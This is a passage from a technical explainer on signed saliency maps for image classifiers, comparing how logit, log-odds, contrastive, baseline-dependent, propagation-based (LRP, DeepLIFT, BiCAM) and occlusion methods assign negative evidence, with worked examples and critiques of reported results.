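For the second most likely class, the pixels that the logit map marked as harmful made the class more likely. The same happened in the other four collections. The logit map seems to have passed the test for the most likely class, but blurring much of any image could pull the two probabilities towards each other, which would produce both results. The comparison somewhat favours the probability map, because the test measures competition between the two leading classes and a logit map doesn't account for other classes, so a correct map of what lowers the "albatross" logit could still fail.

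In another experiment, they changed the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs very slightly in the directions given by the signs of different gradients, and measured the effect on nine networks. The gradient of the probability produced the largest gains in both probability and accuracy. Changes in the logit did not track changes in either one.

### Contrastive scores

A contrastive score is the target class's score minus that of one or more rival classes. With two classes, people already explain this difference. Wang and Wang point out that a classifier with a single sigmoid output for "elephant or zebra" has one score, which plays the same role as the difference between two softmax logits. With more classes, someone has to choose which rivals to subtract and how to weight them.

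In the grass example, subtracting the logit of the strongest rival, "zebra", gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and subtracting the average of both rivals gives 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Now add 997 classes that the grass does not affect and that have almost no probability. The average over rivals shrinks to 1.5/999, so the attribution becomes about +0.498. The contrast with "zebra" is still −1.0. The log-odds still fall too, because the new classes have almost no weight in them.

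Wang and Wang saw this dilution with 200 bird classes, where subtracting the average gave almost the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM. Subtracting only the strongest rival has a different drawback, because the maps for the two leading classes are then exact negatives of each other and contain no information about the third. In one of their photographs, the bird's head supported the most likely class, "groove-billed ani", but supported the third most likely, "shiny cowbird", even more. The weighted contrast showed this stronger support for the cowbird, which the contrast with the strongest rival had missed.

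Grad-CAM also has a "counterfactual" map, which negates the gradient of the target's logit and doesn't subtract a rival class's logit. If $M$ is the unclipped Grad-CAM map, the ordinary version is $\mathrm{ReLU}(M)$ and the counterfactual one is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-M)$. The counterfactual map shows negative evidence as positive numbers, and subtracting it from the ordinary map recovers $M$, signs included. In a tutorial, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) present it as a way to ask what would happen if a region were absent, but a gradient map alone can't establish that.

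Three methods designed to contrast classes compute a signed difference and then set its negative values to zero: contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*), *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025).

| Method | What it subtracts | Negative part |
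|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Grad-CAM | Nothing; it negates the target's gradient | Shown alone, as positive numbers |
| Contrastive relevance propagation (Gu and colleagues) | A relevance map for "everything except the target" | Clipped |
| Weighted contrast (Wang and Wang) | The rivals' average, weighted by probability | Kept |
| Finer-CAM (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.6 times a similar class's logit, averaged over three classes | Clipped |
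| CASE (Williamson and colleagues) | The part of the gradient shared with commonly confused classes | Clipped |

Clipping suits these three methods because they aim to find what is distinctive about the target class. A user who wants negative evidence can remove this last step, but the blue regions will mean something different for each method.

Gu and colleagues observed that relevance propagation gave nearly identical maps for different classes, so they compute a second map for an imaginary opposite class, such as "non-zebra", and subtract it from the target's map. To represent the opposite, they either divide the target's score evenly among all other classes and propagate it back from there, or reverse the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. Both maps distribute the same total score, so if the propagation preserves that total, their difference sums to zero, and the unclipped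 result always contains as much negative relevance as positive, even for an image with no rival object. Blue regions are those that receive a larger share of the score in the opposite map, which doesn't establish that they lower the target's score.

Finer-CAM, by Zhang and colleagues, applies Grad-CAM to $z_t - \gamma z_d$, where $d$ is a class similar to the target $t$. Their example is the blue grosbeak, a bird that has a blue body like the grandala's but different-coloured wings. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the body for both birds, while Finer-CAM highlights the wings. On a dataset of 525 bird species, they covered the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. The difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM.

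Their default of $\gamma = 0.6$ can change the sign of the average contrast. In the grass example, the logit changes give a contrast of 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.4 with "zebra" and +0.5 with "ox", which average +0.05. With $\gamma = 1$ the average is −0.25. Only $\gamma = 1$ cancels a shift shared by all logits. For a signed map, it is therefore better to set $\gamma$ to 1, choose one rival at a time and leave out the ReLU.

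The subtraction also has to come before any clipping. Suppose a location has an unclipped value of −2 for "elephant" and −3 for "zebra". The difference is +1, because the location counts more strongly against "zebra". Clipping sets both values to zero, so the difference between the finished maps is also zero. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results.

CASE uses a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes each class for another, to find the classes most often confused with the target. It averages the gradients of those classes and removes the component of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the average. Williamson and colleagues designed CASE after finding that most of the five popular methods they tested highlighted largely the same pixels for the two most likely classes.

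CASE removes the direction of the rivals' average gradient from the target's gradient, which can give a different result from subtracting the rivals' average score. Suppose the target's gradient for two internal features is (0.5, 1) and the average rival gradient is (1.5, 0). Subtraction gives (−1, 1), so the first feature counts against the target because it helps the rivals three times as much. CASE gives (0, 1), so the first feature looks neutral, and it would still look neutral if the rivals' gradient were doubled or halved, because CASE uses only its direction. Even without its ReLU, then, CASE is a poor choice for finding regions that help a rival more than the target.

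### The effect of the baseline

Many methods multiply a gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline:

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\, g_i$$

In "gradient times input", $g_i$ is the gradient at the image itself and the baseline is zero, while in integrated gradients $g_i$ is the average gradient along the path. In both methods, a pixel that equals its baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the score depends on it.

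Suppose a black ox stands beside the elephant and lowers the elephant score. Against a black baseline, the ox's pixels get zero, so the ox can't appear as negative evidence. If the animal is a zebra, its black stripes get zero and any attribution goes to the white ones. A white baseline gives zero to white pixels instead. Someone who saw only one of these maps might conclude that the classifier reacts to stripes of one colour.

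Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a pixel's attribution. If a model's score falls by 2 for each unit of a pixel's brightness, a pixel with brightness 0.4 has an attribution of −0.8 against black (brightness 0), +1.2 against white (brightness 1) and 0 against a grey of 0.4. All three are correct, because the pixel gives a lower score than a black one, a higher score than a white one and the same score as the grey one.

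*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the problem with two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. With a reference point of zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave different attributions for the two networks. Both methods give no attribution to pixels with a value of zero, which are black for the first network and white for the second. Integrated gradients gave consistent results when the reference was a black image. The same mistake is possible with photographs, because many classifiers first subtract an average colour from the image, so an input of zero represents that colour rather than black.

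Methods that cover regions have the same problem, since covering a black ox with black changes nothing. Blurring helps at the edges but leaves the middle of a large, evenly coloured object almost unchanged. Grad-CAM is less affected because it multiplies gradients by internal activations, not by pixel values. A black ox can activate a filter strongly, so an unclipped Grad-CAM map can still colour it blue.

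Computing the map with both a black and a white baseline will reveal objects that one of them hides. However, keeping only the pixels that are negative in both maps is a poor rule, because in the example above every pixel between black and white gets opposite signs in the two maps. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, still depends on the choice of baselines. In a linear model it is equivalent to comparing the image with the average baseline, so pixels of average brightness get zero. The best comparison for finding out whether an animal's presence counts against the class is probably an image of the same scene without the animal, as far as someone can produce one.

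### Which score suits which question

| Question | Suitable score | Meaning of a negative region |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the elephant? | Logit of "elephant", clipped at zero | Not shown |
| What lowers the "elephant" logit itself? | Logit of "elephant", signed | The region lowers this logit, whatever it does to the others |
| Why is the classifier not more confident in "elephant"? | Log-odds of "elephant" | The region helps the likely rivals more than it helps "elephant" |
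| Why "zebra" and not "elephant"? | Logit of "elephant" minus logit of "zebra" | The region favours "zebra" over "elephant" |
| Why did a classifier with separate yes-or-no outputs reject "elephant"? | Logit of its "elephant" output | The region lowers the probability of "elephant" directly |

The logit is a reasonable choice for finding the object. Wang and Wang concluded that maps of the logit localise better and maps of the probability contrast classes better. For most questions about negative evidence in a softmax classifier, the log-odds are the safer choice, because they include every rival class and don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. If a particular rival matters, the difference between the two logits is easier to interpret.

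Computing attributions for both the logit and the log-odds can help separate the cases in the first section, where covering a zebra always raised the probability of "elephant" but affected its logit differently. If a region's attributions are negative for both, the region lowers the class's own logit, and also lowers it relative to the rivals' logits. If only the log-odds attribution is negative, the effect comes from the rivals' logits. This distinction depends on how the particular network computes its logits, and another network with identical predictions could divide the effect differently.

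Anyone computing the map also has to check which score the code explains. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in the widely used programming library PyTorch usually return logits, so people often apply integrated gradients to the logit, although its inventors proposed it for the probability. They found this confusion in popular tools such as Captum. If a model's outputs for one image don't sum to one, they are not softmax probabilities.

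## Computing signed maps from gradients and internal activations

After choosing a score and a baseline, one still has to divide the score among the pixels. Ancona and colleagues point out that covering a single image piece by piece can take hours. Gradient and propagation methods need only one or a few passes through the network because they estimate a pixel's effect from gradients and internal activations instead of measuring it. Each method computes negative values differently.

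### Gradient × input

The simplest signed method multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the score at that pixel:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The product is negative when the gradient and the input have opposite signs. A bright pixel normally has a positive input, so its attribution is negative when brightening it would lower the score. If the code first subtracts an average colour, a dark pixel has a negative input, and its attribution is negative when brightening it would raise the score.

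Because the slope describes a single point, the method can miss evidence altogether. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output stops changing once the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1. With both inputs at 1, both slopes are zero, so both inputs get zero. Now suppose that two zebras stand beside the elephant, and either one is enough to lower the score as far as it will go. Gradient × input gives zero to both zebras. (Covering one zebra at a time would miss them too, because the other would still hold the score down.)

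The slope can also jump. In another of their examples, a unit outputs zero until its input reaches 10, and then rises one for one. Gradient × input gives 0 at an input of 9.99 but 10.01 at an input of 10.01, although the output has risen only to 0.01. It leaves out the unit's bias of −10, a constant that no pixel represents. If the unit counts against the class, a barely visible change in the picture can turn a neutral patch deep blue on the map.

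### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids both problems by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it as

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The code blends the baseline and the image in evenly spaced steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline. Because the method is complete, the values should add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. If they don't, the code needs more steps. Shrikumar and colleagues got similar results with 5 and 10 steps on handwritten digits, but a deep network for photographs may well need more.

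Integrated gradients and gradient × input give opposite signs for the pixel from the first section, which has score $6x - 5x^2$ and brightness 0.8. The score's slope falls from +6 at black to −2 at the pixel's actual brightness, and averages +2 along the way. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.8 × 2 = +1.6, the same as removal, while gradient × input gave −1.6.

This agreement with removal no longer holds when pixels interact. Suppose the score is $x_1 - 1.5x_1x_2$, both pixels have brightness 1, and the baseline is black. The score is −0.5, and turning the first pixel black raises it to 0, so removal gives the first pixel an attribution of −0.5. Integrated gradients gives it +0.25 and the second pixel −0.75. The slope for the first pixel is $1 - 1.5\alpha$, which is negative only on the last third of the path, where the second pixel is bright enough to reverse the first pixel's effect.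 The average slope over the path is therefore positive.

Both answers fit the total of −0.5. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Completeness does give the numbers a common scale, but it constrains only their sum. If the path brightened the first pixel fully before the second, the attributions would be +1 and −1.5. In the opposite order, they would be −0.5 and 0. Mathematicians have shown that certain lists of desirable properties single out the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

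Ancona and colleagues prove a more general limit. A model must behave linearly for a map's values over every possible set of pixels to add up to the effect of removing that set, because one number per pixel can't describe how pixels work together. This limit applies to gradient × input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule of relevance propagation, the simpler version of DeepLIFT and one-pixel removal.

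### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back, layer by layer, to the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) call the amount each neuron receives its "relevance". They require each layer's relevance to add up to the same total, and want a pixel's relevance to be negative when the pixel is evidence against the class.

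The values in a map can add up to the score without showing which inputs count against the class. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. Every input then gets the same sign as the score, so the map of a positive score can't contain negative evidence.

Their basic rule keeps the signs. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to neuron $j$, and all the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$, then $i$ receives

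$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −2 to a neuron whose relevance is 1. The contributions add up to 1, so dividing the relevance in proportion to them gives the inputs +3 and −2. An input's relevance has the opposite sign from the neuron's whenever its contribution has the opposite sign from the sum. If the neuron's relevance were −1, because the neuron counts against the class, the inputs would receive −3 and +2. A blue pixel may therefore excite a neuron that opposes the class or inhibit one that supports it.

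The basic rule divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the inputs in the example receive 1.5 and −1, and half of the relevance disappears. Another remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

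Here $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions. The rule usually called "alpha 2, beta 1" has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ in this notation, because many later authors write the second term with a minus sign. It gives the two inputs 2 and −1, and the "alpha 1, beta 0" rule gives them 1 and 0. All three results are for the same neuron and inputs, and each adds up to 1.

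The amount of negative relevance therefore depends partly on the rule rather than the model. The effect is larger when the opposing input is weak. If the contributions are +3 and −0.1 and the relevance is still 1, the basic rule gives about 1.03 and −0.03. The alpha 2, beta 1 rule again gives 2 and −1, because it always assigns twice the neuron's relevance to the positive contributions and minus the neuron's relevance to the negative ones, however small they are. Bach and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the user control the importance of positive and negative evidence. They also mention $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, which in the example gives both inputs +0.5, so the input that lowers the neuron's sum looks as helpful as the one that raises it.

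A map from the alpha 2, beta 1 rule can still help to locate negative evidence, but its blue total shouldn't be compared with its red total. The basic rule is easier to interpret for networks that use only ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues prove that it is then identical to gradient × input, as is the epsilon rule if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. The basic rule therefore has the same implicit baseline of zero and the same blind spots as gradient × input. They also found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid units, whose output isn't zero when their input is zero.

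People also mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ to the classification layers and the alpha–beta rule to the convolutional layers below them. It describes the blue areas in its tissue maps as contradicting the class. That is a fair description of their sign, but the intensity of the blue depends on both rules.

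Some of the maps in Bach and colleagues look as expected. When they explained a handwritten 5 as a 3, using a Taylor approximation related to LRP, the strokes that both digits share came out positive, and the vertical bar at the upper left, which a 3 usually lacks, came out negative. In another experiment, they trained a classifier that wasn't a neural network to detect polygons. Polygons came out positive, circles weakly negative, and empty areas close to zero. Under the labelling rule, a circle should make no difference to an image that contains a polygon, so the negative scores on circles must reflect what the classifier learned or how the method divided the score.

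In photographs of aeroplanes, the tail consistently received negative scores. Part of the target object can receive negative scores, as the competition between classes has already shown, but here nobody covered the tail to test whether the aeroplane score would rise.

### DeepLIFT and the RevealCancel rule

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it propagates differences from a reference. The user picks a reference image, which is another name for a baseline, and runs it through the network to record every neuron's reference activation. Each neuron then has a difference $\Delta x$ between its activation for the real image and its reference activation. The contributions to an output $t$ must add up to the output's own difference:

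$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

In the linear part of a layer, DeepLIFT computes an input's contribution as its weight times its difference from a reference value, so the contribution is negative when the two have opposite signs. For a nonlinear unit such as a ReLU, the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale, multiplies each contribution to the unit's input by $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the unit's change in output divided by its change in input, which acts as an average slope. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT with Rescale usually approximates integrated gradients well and is faster to compute.

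Rescale has a weakness that matters a great deal for negative evidence. Suppose a neuron detects trunks, and the zebra inhibits it so strongly that it stays silent. Its output doesn't differ from the reference, so $\Delta y$ is zero and neither animal receives anything. RevealCancel, the second rule, treats the positive and negative parts of the input separately:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$$

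$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big]$$

Each part's score is the average of its effects when added first and when added second. Suppose the elephant contributes +2 to the trunk neuron and the zebra contributes −3, with a reference of zero. The elephant raises the output from 0 to 2 when added first but changes nothing when added after the zebra, so its score is +1. The zebra changes nothing when added first, because a ReLU can't go below zero, but it lowers the output from 2 to 0 when added after the elephant, so its score is −1.

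The following table shows the methods' results for a single ReLU neuron without a bias. The neuron's output is the score, both inputs have a baseline of zero, and each cell gives the values for the positive and the negative input.

| Method | Inputs +3 and −2, output 1 | Inputs +3 and −0.1, output 2.9 | Inputs +2 and −3, output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, basic LRP, DeepLIFT with Rescale | 3, −2 | 3, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
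| LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | 2, −1 | 5.8, −2.9 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, alpha 1, beta 0 | 1, 0 | 2.9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 2, −1 | 2.95, −0.05 | 1, −1 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1, −2 | 2.9, −0.1 | 0, −2 |

In the last case, removing the negative input would raise the output from 0 to 2, but RevealCancel is the only propagation method that gives that input a negative value. So a region that reduces a neuron's output to zero can look neutral, while one that only lowers the output looks blue. Averaging gradients along a path doesn't help, because the neuron's output stays at zero along the whole path.

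RevealCancel's −1 is still only half the effect of removal. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that RevealCancel divides the joint effect of inputs, which none of them has alone, equally between the positive and the negative group. In the first column, the positive input alone is worth 3 and the negative one alone is worth 0, but together they produce 1. Their joint effect is therefore −2, and each group is assigned −1.

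Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA, where they knew which short patterns mattered. One of the network's outputs indicates whether two particular patterns are both present, so when they are, both should get positive values. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale occasionally gave a strong match for one of the patterns a total of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The test is useful because the right answer was known, but it covers only supporting evidence that had wrongly disappeared or turned negative, so it doesn't show whether opposing evidence gets a minus sign.

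Their test on handwritten digits comes a little closer. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's attribution for "3" from its attribution for "8", erased up to 157 of the pixels with the largest differences (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards "3". A pixel can rank highly because it supports "8", because it counts against "3", or both. Over 1,000 images, RevealCancel did better than the gradient methods, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Because the ranking combines both kinds of evidence, part of RevealCancel's advantage could come from better positive values.

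However, RevealCancel can also assign nonzero values to irrelevant inputs. If a neuron stays inactive because its inputs are only noise, Rescale correctly gives those inputs zero, while RevealCancel may give them positive and negative values. In the DNA experiments, the cleanest maps came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. This combination seems a sensible starting point for photographs, though they are very different from DNA sequences.

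Keeping the signs during propagation also affects whether the map depends on the class. In some methods, repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices gradually erases the information about where the backward pass started, so different classes get almost the same map. This failure is called convergence. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) identifies this mixing as the reason DeepLIFT does not converge. A version of DeepLIFT without the mixing did converge. The alpha 1, beta 0 rule of LRP uses only positive contributions and also lacks this mixing, so its maps probably converge as well as having no blue (negative) pixels.

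Another drawback of LRP and DeepLIFT is that they can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes. Both methods also fit transformers poorly in their original form. The LRP formulas assume that a neuron adds up separate contributions from its inputs before applying a function to the sum, but attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with Rescale can lose completeness when a network multiplies two signals, and they advise against using it for such networks.

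### BiCAM: a signed map for vision transformers

BiCAM, the method of Su and Luo that produced the elephant and zebra maps in the first section, does not propagate relevance through the attention layers. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector and has an additional vector, the class token, that collects information for the final decision. Each layer has several attention heads. In each head, every patch has a value vector, and the class token takes an average of these vectors, weighted by the attention weights. BiCAM uses the last two thirds of the layers, or 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16, the model Su and Luo mainly tested.

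1. For each head in these layers, the code records the value vectors and the raw attention scores from the class token to the patches. It divides the scores by a "temperature" of 2 before applying softmax, which spreads the attention more evenly.
2. It computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to the class token's output in each layer.
3. For each patch, it multiplies the value vector by the gradient, number by number, and adds up the products. It multiplies the result by the patch's attention weight, then sums over heads and layers.

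With $\alpha$ for the attention weight, $V$ for the value vector and $w$ for the gradient, patch $n$ gets

$$M_n = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha_{h,n}^{(l)}\,\big(V_{h,n}^{(l)} \cdot w_h^{(l)}\big)$$

where $l$ runs over the chosen layers and $h$ over the heads. The code arranges the results in a grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. No step clips negative values, as the final ReLU in Grad-CAM does.

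Attention weights are never negative, so any negative score comes from the dot product of value and gradient. For example, a zebra patch with a value vector of (1, 2) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.75) has a dot product of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. If its attention weight is 0.3, that head contributes −0.3, whereas attention rollout would have used only the weight of 0.3.

The class token also attends to itself, so each head produces one more value, which BiCAM discards before drawing the map. At a temperature of 1, this value and the patch values add up to the gradient times the class token's output from that head. BiCAM is thus close to gradient × input, applied inside the network and divided among the patches. At a temperature of 2, the sum no longer holds, because the map uses different attention weights from the model's. When several layers are added up, the total also no longer corresponds to any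 particular change in the score. By the later layers, each patch vector contains information from other patches, so a blue square on the zebra may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

BiCAM's negative values describe the effect of a tiny change, not of removal. Su and Luo also warn that the method inherits noise from the gradients.

#### Removing patches in order

To measure faithfulness, they zeroed an image's 196 patches one by one, once with the highest values first and once with the lowest values first, and computed the area under the accuracy curve for each order. Their score is the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area. AG-CAM, the closest competitor, also combines attention with gradients.

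| Method | ImageNet, lowest first (higher is better) | ImageNet, highest first (lower is better) | Faithfulness, ImageNet | Faithfulness, VOC | Faithfulness, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| LRP-based CAM | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AG-CAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

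On ImageNet, AG-CAM is slightly better at finding the most important patches, but BiCAM wins overall because it is better at finding the least important ones. This would fit the idea that BiCAM's negative values contain useful information. But the pattern reverses on VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs with several objects each, where the test used images with two classes and negative evidence should matter most. There, BiCAM leads AG-CAM by only about 0.003 when the lowest patches are removed first, and nearly all of its advantage comes from the highest patches. The areas for the lowest-first order are already above 0.92 for both methods, which leaves little room for improvement. Removing patches in rank order can also show only that blue patches belong at the bottom of the ranking, not that their values should be negative.

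#### Overlap with objects

Su and Luo also measured how well the maps overlap with outlined objects, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the map and the object share divided by the area covered by either one. On VOC and COCO, they compared BiCAM's positive part with the target objects and its negative part with the other objects.

| Map and object | IoU, VOC | IoU, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout, target | 0.0686 | 0.1332 |
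| LRP-based CAM, target | 0.1677 | 0.1162 |
| AG-CAM, target | 0.3561 | 0.2807 |
| BiCAM positive part, target | 0.3700 | 0.2971 |
| BiCAM negative part, other objects | 0.2588 | 0.1141 |

Su and Luo conclude that the negative maps capture competing regions "rather than random noise". This is plausible on VOC, where the negative part overlaps with the other objects better than two of the older methods overlap with the targets, but on COCO it has the lowest IoU in the table. The comparison also mixes two tasks, because the other methods were locating target objects. Su and Luo write that the negative part has no direct counterpart among existing methods, but gradient × input or a signed LRP rule could have served as one. A randomly placed map of the same size would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance.

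On ImageNet, where the whole signed map was compared with the object, BiCAM had a slightly higher IoU than AG-CAM (0.5419 against 0.5212), but much lower precision (0.5901 against 0.8299) and much higher recall (0.9288 against 0.6276). Its maps covered nearly all of the object and a lot of background. The BiCAM paper attributes this to keeping the signs. The scaling could also contribute, since the maps were min-max scaled and everything above 0.5 was kept. If the most negative value in a map is larger in magnitude than the most positive one, zero ends up above 0.5 and neutral patches count as part of the object.

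The choice of layers and temperature had a large effect on these results. On VOC, the IoU of the positive part fell from 0.3700 with the published settings to 0.2840 with all 12 layers and 0.2093 with only the last 4. Temperatures of 1 and 3 lowered it to 0.105 and 0.2060. However, faithfulness was better with all 12 layers (0.4746) and with a temperature of 3 (0.4900) than with the published settings (0.4626). The published settings therefore suit localisation, and someone who cares more about agreement with the model's behaviour might want different ones.

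In the slides for their conference talk, Su and Luo ask whether scenes with two objects favour a method with two colours, and show examples with more than two objects. In their map of a scene with one object, a grasshopper, the insect is red and the background is blue, but the map alone doesn't show whether the background lowers the score or merely differs from the insect.

#### Detecting attacks from the balance of red and blue

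Su and Luo suspected that adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier fail, disturb the balance between positive and negative evidence. They measured this balance with the ratio

$$\mathrm{PNR} = \frac{\text{sum of the positive values}}{\text{sum of the sizes of the negative values} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They tested three standard attacks on VOC images with at least two classes and measured the change in this ratio from the clean image to the attacked one. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

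| Attack | Average change in ratio | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | +0.57 | 0.31 | 0.781 |
| C&W | +0.79 | 0.37 | 0.842 |
| MI-FGSM | +0.46 | 0.27 | 0.764 |
| Average | +0.61 | 0.32 | 0.796 |

All three attacks made the maps redder on average. A detector with an AUROC of 0.796 performs well above chance but would still raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. The measure is also hard to use in practice because it subtracts the clean image's ratio, and a defender who receives a suspicious picture usually doesn't have the clean version. A defender who does have it could compare the two pictures directly.

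It is unclear how the AUROC values relate to this difference. A clean image has a change of zero by definition. If the changes under PGD roughly follow a bell curve with the mean and spread in the table, about 97% of attacked images would have a change above zero, and the AUROC would be about 0.97 instead of 0.781. The clean images may have been scored differently, such as by their plain ratio. In that case, the detector would not need a clean copy of each image, and 0.781 would be the more relevant figure.

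Su and Luo did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it. An attacker who can compute the ratio could try to hold it constant while changing the prediction. The result justifies further study of the balance of red and blue, but it does not yet show that the ratio can serve as a defence.

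BiCAM needs one forward and one backward pass and no extra training, and it ran 8.4 times as fast as the LRP-based method. With small changes, it also works with two other transformer designs, DeiT and Swin.

### Negative values by design

Attribution Equilibrium, the method Nam and Lee (2024) present in *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium*, aims to make the positive evidence stand out by pushing everything irrelevant below zero. Before passing relevance back through a layer, it rescales the positive and negative parts to the same total size, then multiplies the positive part by a user-chosen factor between 1 and 2. It also gives negative relevance to inactive neurons and subtracts a uniform amount from the active ones.

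The subtraction alone can turn a neutral region blue. If three regions have values of +3, 0 and −2, and the method subtracts 1 from each, they become +2, −1 and −3. The middle region is now blue, although removing it would leave the score unchanged. In tests on VOC images with the network VGG16, only 12.5% of the pixels in Nam and Lee's maps were positive, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM, and the highest value fell on the right object slightly more often. That is an improvement for finding an object, but a reader can't tell from these maps whether the zebra lowers the score for "elephant", because neutral regions such as the sky may also be marked blue.

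## Computing signed maps by removing parts of the image

One can find a region's effect without gradients by removing the region and running the classifier again. This works for any classifier, even one whose internals are hidden. The simplest version, occlusion, covers one patch at a time with a grey square and subtracts the new score from the original, as in the first section's removal formula. If covering the zebra raises the probability of "elephant" from 0.51 to 0.91, the zebra gets −0.40. The minus sign comes directly from the subtraction, so the method can't lose it.

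Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, divide methods of this kind into two steps. The first finds the prediction without the patch, and the second measures how much it differs from the original prediction.

### Filling the gap

A grey square placed over part of an image can itself affect the classifier. Over a patch of sky, it might look like elephant skin and raise the score for "elephant", which would make the sky appear to count against that class. Yi and colleagues point out that photographs, unlike handwritten digits, have no colour that means "no information".

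Prediction difference analysis (PDA), which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2017, fills the gap with plausible content instead. It models how the missing pixels depend on the surrounding ones, draws several possible versions of the patch, runs the classifier on each, and averages the probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x \text{ without } R) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p\big(c \mid x \text{ with } R \text{ replaced by sample } n\big)$$

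Averaging over samples can change the sign of a patch. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.8 in the full image, 0.9 when the patch is replaced with half of the samples, and 0.6 with the other half. The average is 0.75, so the patch counts slightly in favour of the class. A method that tried only one sample would, half of the time, find that the patch counts against the class.

Replacing a patch in this way compares it with what would usually appear there. As Yi and colleagues explain, a patch therefore gets a high value only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. This makes it hard to find a large rival object. They use patches of 8 × 8 pixels and sample the replacement from a neighbourhood of 24 × 24. In the middle of a zebra's flank, that neighbourhood contains only stripes, so the replacement is probably more stripes and the score hardly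 changes. Measuring the effect of the whole zebra requires removing all of it.

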